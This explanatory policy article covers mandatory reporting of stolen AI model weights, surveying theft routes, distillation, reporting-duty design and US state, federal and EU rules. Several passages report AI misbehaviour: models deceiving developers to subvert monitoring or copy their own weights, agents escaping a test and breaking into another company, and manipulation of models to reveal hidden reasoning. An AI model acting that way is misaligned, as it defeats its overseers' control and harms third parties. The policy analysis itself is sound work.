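# Mandatory reporting of stolen or leaked AI model weights and its effect on diversion

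## What weight theft is and what a duty to report it involves

Mandatory reporting of stolen model weights is a legal duty on an AI developer to tell a government body when someone has copied one of its models without permission. Several US laws and bills contain some version of this duty. Their supporters hope that an early report gives the government and other companies a chance to limit what happens to the copy. Whether it does is hard to check, because the public knows of few thefts and no study measures the effect of a reporting duty.

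### Weights, and why a copy is enough

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. A developer starts from random values and adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the model answers well. The final numbers encode everything the model can do, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. To run the model, a person needs those files, a fairly short program that applies the numbers to an input, and enough chips to do so at a useful speed.

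Some developers give away their models' weights. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes these "open weight" models as ones whose numerical weights and biases the public can download. Other developers keep the weights and sell metered access to a model on their own servers. AI Central's *Cui Bono* distinguishes these closed models from open ones. Theft is a worry for closed models, and most of all for frontier models, which are highly capable general models. Several US laws and bills define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

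A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place and the developer's service running as before. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second. Spreading the transfer over thirty days requires only about six megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses. The evidence left behind is indirect, such as an odd entry in an access log, unexplained traffic, or perhaps the model turning up somewhere it should not be. The time between the theft and the developer's discovery of it is called the detection lag, and it has no inherent upper limit.

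The developer also cannot switch off a stolen copy, whereas a provider can cut off hackers who hijack a company's paid access to a language model, a crime that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relays their figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day in some incidents, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before someone revoked the access. Revoking access works because the hijacked requests still run through the provider's servers. Someone with the weights never has to contact the developer again, so the developer cannot see how the copy is used, and any filters it runs alongside the model stay on its own machines. The refusals that training built into the weights remain in the copy, but whoever holds it can remove them with further training.

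Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of weights they publish on purpose, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A stolen copy has similar limits, since it needs chips to run and becomes outdated as newer models overtake it. Becoming outdated matters more to a commercial rival than to someone who wants one dangerous capability that the model already has.

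### Four ways to lose control of weights

Exfiltration means copying weights without permission from the systems where the developer keeps them. Diversion is broader and covers any transfer of weights to a person or use that the developer or the law did not allow, even if nobody broke into anything. Four kinds of event can lead to diversion, and they differ mainly in who is in a position to notice them.

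The most familiar kind of weight theft is by an outsider, who gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed two such intrusions in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. For the second, Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data, citing the company's statement of 9 November. Neither account mentions frontier weights. Fireworks' business is largely in open models, which anyone can download, so the weights worth stealing there were probably customers' own modified versions. The thieves took material belonging to many companies from a firm that hosted it, and the host knew before the owners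 did. A reporting duty that applied only to a model's developer would not cover the first party to learn of such a theft.

An employee or contractor with legitimate access can copy weights without breaking in, and the log entry may look like normal work. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage and asked how they detect and guard against it, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reproduces questions from the letter to Amazon, including how many Chinese nationals have privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed. The cases on record make insider theft of weights more plausible, but they involve other secrets.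 Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, and in January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

A lawful recipient can also leak the weights, as when a researcher or tester approved by the developer posts the files or passes them on. This happened in 2023 with LLaMA, which Meta had offered to researchers who applied for access. Such leaks often become public within days, so they are relatively easy to detect.

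The fourth event is diversion by a licensed holder. For example, a cloud company that runs a copy of a model under contract might let a barred customer use it, or move the files to a country where the licence does not allow them. This is not theft in the usual sense. Because there is no intrusion to detect, the developer will probably learn of the breach only if the holder admits it or an audit finds it.

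### Distillation is something else

In distillation, an imitator asks a model many questions through the interface that paying customers use, then trains a second model on the answers. The second model behaves in some respects like the first, but the imitator never obtains the first model's weights.

OpenAI's account of a campaign against its models shows the difference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports OpenAI's claim that operators tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning from 1 July 2026, and that the activity surged late in the month. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but could not say whether all the operators were one actor. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into showing the reasoning and did not break its encryption,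 read stored conversations or compromise a database.

ANI's *US Probes Chinese AI Firms Over National Security and Data Risks* reports that the House select committee on China thinks distillation can be a legitimate development method. The committee is concerned about distillation that involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, bypassed access controls and broken terms of service.

Political language tends to blur these distinctions. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". AI Central writes that the White House accused a Chinese startup in July of "stealing frontier capabilities". Neither claim is about stolen weights, though someone new to the subject could easily think both are.

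The distinction matters for a reporting duty. A developer can find evidence of distillation in its own customer records and close the accounts involved. OpenAI also shared its findings through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is probably only weak evidence that developers readily report bad news, because a company that reports distillation presents itself as the victim of an unscrupulous rival, while one that reports stolen weights admits that its security failed.

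### The parts of a reporting duty

A legislator who writes a duty to report has at least seven things to settle.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or state of knowledge that creates the duty, such as a confirmed theft, a suspected one or a failed attempt |
| Clock start | The moment from which time runs: discovery, reasonable belief or a formal determination |
| Window | The time allowed between the start of the clock and the first report |
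| Recipient | Who receives the report: a regulator, the police, a security agency, affected customers or the public |
| Content | What the developer must tell: which model, how much of it left, how, and who may have it |
| Confidentiality | Whether the recipient keeps the report private, and what else it may do with it |
| Penalty | What a developer risks by reporting late, falsely or not at all |

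The event that starts the clock on a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length, though debate tends to focus on length because hours and days are easy to compare. In the second Fireworks breach, for example, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, according to Greig. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity that same day. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, says it heard of an incident on 2 November and was told on 6 November that the attackers might have reached Notion's customers' data. Fireworks published its updated notice on 9 November.

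If a duty required companies to report within 72 hours, the deadline would depend on what starts the clock. If the clock starts at suspicious activity, the report is due on 27 October. If it starts when the company is ready to tell a customer that data may have been taken, the report is due thirteen days later, on 9 November, assuming the notice of 6 November concerned this second breach.

A very early report will be a poor one, because a company rarely knows on the first day what was taken. The usual solution is staged reporting, in which the company sends a short first notice and then fuller reports as it establishes the facts.

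Who receives a report affects how confidential it is. Fireworks told law enforcement, its customers and eventually the public, and each could act on the news differently. A confidential notice goes to a government body that does not publish it. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including the thief, who may not have known until then that the victim had noticed. Some proposals add use protection, which bars the government from using a report as evidence or grounds for enforcement against the developer that filed it. This makes reporting less legally risky, but it also removes some of the pressure on developers whose security was careless.

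Penalties for failing to report are especially hard to enforce for weight theft. A regulator can impose them only if it learns of the theft some other way, and because the thief copies the files, outsiders don't see anything missing.

### How a report could reduce diversion

A report protects nobody by itself. For a duty to reduce the misuse of a stolen model, a sequence has to run to its end:

1. Someone takes the weights.
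2. The developer detects it.
3. The developer reports it to a body that can act.
4. That body, or others whom it warns, acts in time.
5. The action leaves the thief, or whoever has the copy next, with less ability or opportunity to misuse it.

A duty to report does nothing about a particular stolen copy unless the theft is detected and promptly reported to an office that has the power to act and knows what to do.

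A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let *d* be the chance that the developer detects a theft, *a* the chance that a report leads to timely action, and *m* the chance that the action really does reduce misuse, each given that the earlier steps went well. Let *r₀* be the chance that a developer reports a detected theft when no law obliges it to, and *r₁* the chance when one does. The share of thefts in which the duty makes a difference is then

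*d* × (*r₁* − *r₀*) × *a* × *m*

The law can be credited only with the difference between *r₁* and *r₀*, since some victims would have called the authorities anyway. Suppose detection is 60%, reporting rises from 50% to 90%, timely action is 50% and useful effect is 40%. These numbers are invented, though not chosen to make the duty look weak, and the result is just under 5%. Nobody knows the real values. The formula is useful mainly for showing which factors an argument about the duty has to address. A stiffer penalty raises only *r₁*, and if *m* is close to zero because nobody can contain a copy once it is out, more reporting will do little to help.

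Weights also compare worst with other stolen data on *m*. In the Fireworks affair, an intruder used stolen credentials to publish a malicious extension under the name of Cursor, a maker of coding software. Cursor said it found and blocked the last of the attackers' activity on 1 November, according to Inc. Russia. A company can cancel a stolen credential, but it can't do the same to a set of weights on somebody else's disk.

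Reporting might have two other benefits, neither of which depends on recovering the stolen copy. A report might let other developers fix the same vulnerability before the thief tries to exploit it against them. The prospect of having to report a theft might also push developers to spend more on security beforehand, which could prevent some thefts altogether. Both benefits are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

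### How little is on record

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alexandra Alper of Reuters, who saw the letters, reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access the companies' model weights, and how the companies defend against such attempts. He warned that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

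Alper contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases in which malicious actors have stolen weights. The number of known thefts may be small because thieves have seldom succeeded, because developers have not noticed the thefts, or because developers have noticed and kept quiet. A duty to report would directly change only the last of these. Even a senior member of the committee most concerned with the matter had to ask for the figures by letter, five months after two senators had put related questions to nine companies. Full answers would reveal any thefts that the companies know of and have not disclosed, but not how many they have missed.

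## What current laws and bills require when weights are taken

As of December 2026, California has the only American law in force that specifically requires AI developers to report incidents involving model weights, and it does not cover thefts in which nobody is harmed. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that also exclude such thefts, but these have yet to take effect. Two bills in Congress would cover them, though little time remains to pass either. The European Union covers stolen weights through a voluntary code attached to its AI Act.

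### The texts and their status

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

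On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment replacing the version of New York's RAISE Act she had approved in December. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Sources differ on its start date. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, says the bill takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core duties, including incident reporting, to 1 January 2028.

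In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California. It went to two committees on 23 July and had gone no further by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has one sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

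Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcomes, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list stolen weights. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which explicitly includes exfiltration of its weights. A developer who has not signed can more easily argue that a theft without consequences is not a serious incident.

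| Text | Trigger for weights | Clock start | Window | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
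| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; suitable authority in 24-hour cases | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 or 2028) | Same as California | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | State emergency management agency and attorney general; suitable authority in 24-hour cases | Partial exemption from freedom-of-information law | Civil penalties, no private lawsuits |
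| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights. Act: serious incident | Code: awareness of the model's involvement | Code: 5 days. Act: without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials have a duty of confidentiality | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police in 24-hour cases | Confidential channel, need-to-know access; state attorneys general may opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
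| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Unauthorised access, theft, credible attempted theft, or evidence of exfiltration | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from disclosure laws, with use protection | $2 million per violation per day |

### The injury condition

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York uses the same wording. Illinois has the same condition, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. The FRONTIER Act uses California's definition but doesn't require death or injury.

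Those seven words mean that a state learns of a theft only after the stolen model has hurt someone, if it learns at all. The developer must first hear of the injury and then connect it to the stolen weights. It may never make that connection because it cannot see how the thief uses the copy.

The condition also keeps the fastest deadline in the state laws from applying before anyone is hurt. All three states require notice within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer learns that a violent group holds its weights and plans to use them within days. If nobody has been injured yet, the theft is not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not have to give notice within 24 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to call the police within a day.

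The California and New York definitions also include a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. A developer could therefore have to report a model that used deception to copy its own weights outside the company, but not a spy who copied the same files. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require a report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of certain incidents, which include a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights but not theft by people.

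A state might still learn in other ways of a theft that injured nobody. California and New York require large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and can fine a company that breaks its own framework. If a company voluntarily promised in its framework to notify the government of any theft, the state could fine it for failing to do so.

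SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reasonably believed that a stolen model posed such a danger could report it even if the company had no duty to. The law's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property, but this definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not widen the company's own duty.

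### How New York changed its trigger

New York's legislature began with a wider trigger for reporting. The bill it passed in June 2025, S. 6953-B, required developers to report a "safety incident", which the law firm Willkie (2025) describes as a known case of critical harm or an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill's list of incidents that could give such evidence included theft of a frontier model's weights and unauthorised access to them.

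A developer would thus have had to report a theft before anyone was harmed, but only if something about the theft, perhaps the model's abilities or the thief's identity, showed that the risk of disaster had risen. Whether the risk had risen would have been open to dispute, whereas under the final law the dispute is over whether an injury has happened.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. Much of the bargaining concerned the deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators got the window back down to 72 hours and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, which Route Fifty treated as a significant reversal in their favour. The memo that accompanied Hochul's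 signature was less clear about whether a reasonable belief is enough. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes it, the 72 hours would run from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred.

The text that followed, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains both starting points. It also repeals the earlier article in full and adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its injury condition. Legislators kept the shorter window, but it no longer applies to a theft that has only raised the risk of harm. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

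Route Fifty's account suggests that the change came about because the governor wanted New York's law to match California's, which included the injury condition. The change may still have been a deliberate decision that theft alone should not count.

### A suspected theft on Monday

Suppose that at 09:00 on a Monday a developer suspects that someone has copied the weights of its frontier model. At 09:00 on Wednesday its investigators confirm the copying. No one has been harmed. The table shows what would apply if every law and bill were in force, the developer had signed the EU Code, and the AI Incident Reporting Act covered its model.

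| Text | Report due? | To whom | Deadline if the clock starts on Monday | Deadline if the clock starts on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | – | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | AI Office | Saturday | The following Monday |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Thursday, 09:00 | Saturday, 09:00 |
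| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | The following Monday | The following Wednesday |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a developer notices something suspicious on Monday and learns more by Wednesday, the start date depends on what it saw on Monday. If it saw an unexplained rise in traffic leaving a storage system, a faulty backup might be the cause, and the developer could reasonably defend a Wednesday start. If the logs showed the account of an engineer on leave opening the weight files, a Wednesday start would be much harder to defend. The bill counts unauthorised access as an incident, so the 72 hours could run from Monday even if nobody yet knew whether any files had been taken.

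The test also depends on the facts the developer has, and the developer cannot gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from them. It leaves open whose knowledge counts if, for example, an analyst has the decisive log entry on Monday and the company's lawyers hear of it on Tuesday.

The AI Incident Reporting Act starts its seven-day reporting period when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. On one reading, this is more lenient than the FRONTIER Act, because the developer must actually hold the belief, not just have the facts. But the bill also covers attempts, so the period could start while a developer is still unsure whether any weights were taken, if it has good reason to think someone tried to take them. The bill limits this to attempts that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect" of obtaining the weights,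 which gives the developer some room to delay while it makes that assessment.

The bill would also require a developer to report an attempted theft that was reasonably likely to succeed, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and failed only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

For a signatory of the EU Code, the five-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of the breach, but the Code also applies when the developer reasonably suspects that its model was involved in one. This supports the Saturday deadline if Monday's evidence was good.

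In the three states, the developer may lawfully leave the theft unreported. But if someone uses the copy to injure a person ten weeks later, and the developer learns of the injury and traces it to the stolen model, California would give the developer 15 days from discovery to report it. Illinois would give it 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

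New York's answer is less certain, because S. 8828 sets a deadline of 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief. Those facts will normally arrive before a determination does, so the reasonable-belief deadline controls if the developer must meet both, and the determination deadline controls if meeting either is enough. The law gives the state rulemaking powers, which it could use to settle the point before a real case does.

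If New York had kept its first version, the developer in the example would have had to report the theft to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division by Thursday or Saturday morning. This duty would have applied only if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

### What the recipient learns and may do

A report under the California or New York law must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither law specifically requires the developer to say who may have the weights or how they got out, though a useful description would include both. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more specific and requires the developer to report, as far as it knows, the suspected threat actor, the method of attack, the vulnerability and the safeguard that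 failed. Other developers would need roughly that information to protect themselves.

The texts also differ on follow-up reports. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. Moran's bill requires supplemental reports as new material information becomes available, and the EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.

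The state offices must review the reports they receive, but they can decide whether to pass them on. California's office may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. New York's may send it to other government bodies. The chance that a report leads to timely action, *a* in the earlier formula, therefore depends on what officials in an emergency agency and a financial regulator decide. The federal bills give the first decision to the Commerce Department, which already administers export controls on technology. Moran's bill also lets the department share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and requires it to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

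Moran's bill gives developers the strongest protection against having their reports used against them. Nobody may use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, and no government may use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The government can still use a report to respond to a threat and to enforce the reporting duty itself, and anyone can hold the developer liable using information from elsewhere. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a state attorney general who opts in receives developers' reports and may sue developers for violating the bill's transparency and reporting rules.

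Penalties vary widely, mainly because some accumulate daily. Suppose a company conceals a theft for ninety days after its report was due. The maximum penalty would be $90 million under the FRONTIER Act and $180 million under Moran's bill. If the theft had caused an injury, it would fall under California's law, which caps the penalty for a single failure to report at $1 million. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. California and New York require all frontier developers to report but penalize only large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to make a required report would face no fine under either state's law.

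The two federal bills and the laws of California and New York place the reporting duty on the model's developer. Moran's bill also covers companies that substantially modify a model. A company that only hosts another firm's weights would not have to report their theft.

### The federal position without a new law

Congress had not agreed on a federal AI framework by late July 2026, which left AI to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). President Trump has signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reports. Voluntary reviews cannot require a developer to disclose a theft, though they may build working relationships between developers and officials.

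According to Rep. Lofgren's office, the House science committee has approved another voluntary scheme, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities and failures. It could give developers a common vocabulary for reporting security problems, but they would still choose whether to report a theft.

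The federal government briefly regulated weights through export controls. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled exports, so sending them abroad could require a licence. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

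Even if the rule had survived, it would probably have revealed few thefts, because it governed transfers that a holder of the weights chose to make, and thieves would not have applied for a licence. It was more relevant to licensed holders who move a model to a forbidden country. Export controls on AI continued after the rule ended. Roll Call reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department issued controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. The department can evidently act quickly against a model when it can reach the developer, but this does not show that it could do the same against a stolen copy in unknown hands.

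If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would largely displace the state duties. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would preempt state laws that impose new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's. The bill would strengthen protections for stolen weights, although preemption often weakens state protections, because it would remove the states' condition that a theft must lead to an injury before it has to be reported. If the bill lapses in January, developers will have state duties with different deadlines and recipients, none of which cover thefts that have not led to an injury.

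From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require developers to report a theft of weights until someone has died or been injured as a result, so a report that lists no thefts would be poor evidence that none had happened.

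## Three positions on mandatory reporting

The rule that a theft must be reported to a state only if it injures someone began as a compromise in California. By September 2025, legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen changes, one of which limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Theft of weights was presumably one of these categories, since the injury condition now applies to it.

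People who have argued publicly about mandatory reporting take roughly three positions. Some want any serious compromise of weights reported promptly, even if it has harmed no one. Others want to limit the duty to grave events, allow time to investigate, and keep exposure of trade secrets low. A third group would put the effort into preventing theft, because nobody can take back a copied file. Most were writing about incident reporting in general or about a whole bill, and mentioned weights in passing or not at all.

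### Reporting a theft before anyone is hurt

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in detail for reporting thefts that have harmed nobody. They wrote it for LawAI, a research organisation that works on AI and law, in response to OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a developer understands its models and their failures far better than any official does, and has reasons to keep a serious failure to itself. A law that requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage does little about this, because by then the government and the public will have heard anyway. Arnold and Llerena also think it is a mistake to require proof that an incident was grave before it must be reported, since the facts that would prove it often come out only when someone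 investigates. They would therefore require developers to report "issues of the highest concern, like model theft or loss of control" even when they have caused no harm.

When a developer first discovers that someone has stolen a model's weights, it may not know whether the thief is a commercial rival, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang. The danger depends largely on who the thief is, and an intelligence agency may be better placed than the developer to find out.

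Arnold and Llerena think a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from the police and others, but that many events can wait longer. If rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage, they would accept a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for one. They don't say whether a stolen model is one of the urgent cases, but they call it an issue of the highest concern, which suggests that it is. They also want clear rules on confidentiality. They support a broad trigger partly because the report takes little effort to write, and would keep the narrow triggers for more onerous disclosures.

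They are more demanding about what happens after a report is made. "Information is only as valuable as the actions it informs", they write, and a report that sits in a state agency with limited authority imposes most of the burden of reporting but brings little of the benefit. They want agencies to have investigative powers, to pass reports to officials who can act, and to warn other companies with the same vulnerability.

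Rep. Nathaniel Moran has described his AI Incident Reporting Act as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to Reuters, as relayed by PYMNTS. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he says he wants to ensure that the government has "the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong. In the same announcement, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports the bill because he wants leaders to be able to respond before incidents grow into larger threats. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and also a supporter, says the government needs a reliable view of dangerous capabilities, and that the bill provides one "without dictating how companies innovate".

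The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have said less about theft. Rep. Jay Obernolte promises "timely reporting of serious safety incidents" in his *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, refers to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and says such incidents shouldn't be kept secret. None of the six sponsors mentions weights. Their bill is evidence that they want to hear of a theft before it injures anyone, because it leaves out California's injury condition. They also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in their discussion draft to 72 hours.

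Bullock (2026), also writing for LawAI, gives a reason in *Congress Should Do Something* for sending the reports to the federal government. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will have to respond, because the states lack the expertise and the constitutional standing. He argues that an agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now with routine work such as reading incident reports. As an example of responding without that preparation, he cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. In his view, the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers meant for other purposes.

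Bullock has doubts about the Commerce Department as the recipient, though, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns and the department might not treat the work as a priority. Bullock also opposed the discussion draft as written because it would have displaced too much state law.

An older argument concerns the effect of reporting on developers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expected outside scrutiny to give less cautious developers a reason to invest more in safety. They proposed that developers report cybersecurity incidents and near misses as well as concrete harms, so scrutiny might also encourage investment in security.

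### Keeping the duty narrow

Governor Hochul objected to New York's first bill mainly because she considered it imprecise. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her approval memo as saying the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her remedy was to start the reporting window when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. She did not oppose regulating AI companies, and Route Fifty reports that she contrasted her concern about AI's harms with the federal government's lack of concern.

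Davis Wright Tremaine quotes another passage of the memo, which allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. A thief who retrains a stolen copy is presumably an unaffiliated third party, so the allowance would suit a case in which a stolen model has injured someone and the developer has never seen the altered version.

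In California, both sides called for precision. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the Assembly committee that companies would have to report "carefully defined critical safety incidents". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The committee noted, however, that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The committee's analysis doesn't identify who asked for the harm condition or why.

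In July 2025, according to the same committee's earlier analysis, the bill had the Attorney General, the state's chief law enforcer, administer the reporting system. By September, the same negotiations had moved that job to the Office of Emergency Services. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both changes lower the risk for a developer deciding whether to report a theft that its own carelessness made possible.

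NetChoice, a trade association, objected more broadly to New York's bill. In a letter to Hochul on its behalf, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued that the bill blamed developers for what malicious actors do, relied on vague standards such as "unreasonable risk", and would divert resources from innovation to compliance. He also argued that it would violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak about their products' potential harms.

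Hedger doesn't specifically discuss incident reports in his letter, and his constitutional argument is about the safety documents that the bill required companies to publish. Some of his other objections apply readily to theft. When someone steals a model, the developer is the victim, so a large fine for a late report could seem to punish the wrong party. His complaint about vagueness also applies to New York's original reporting trigger, since a developer that didn't know who had its weights would have struggled to judge whether the risk of critical harm had risen.

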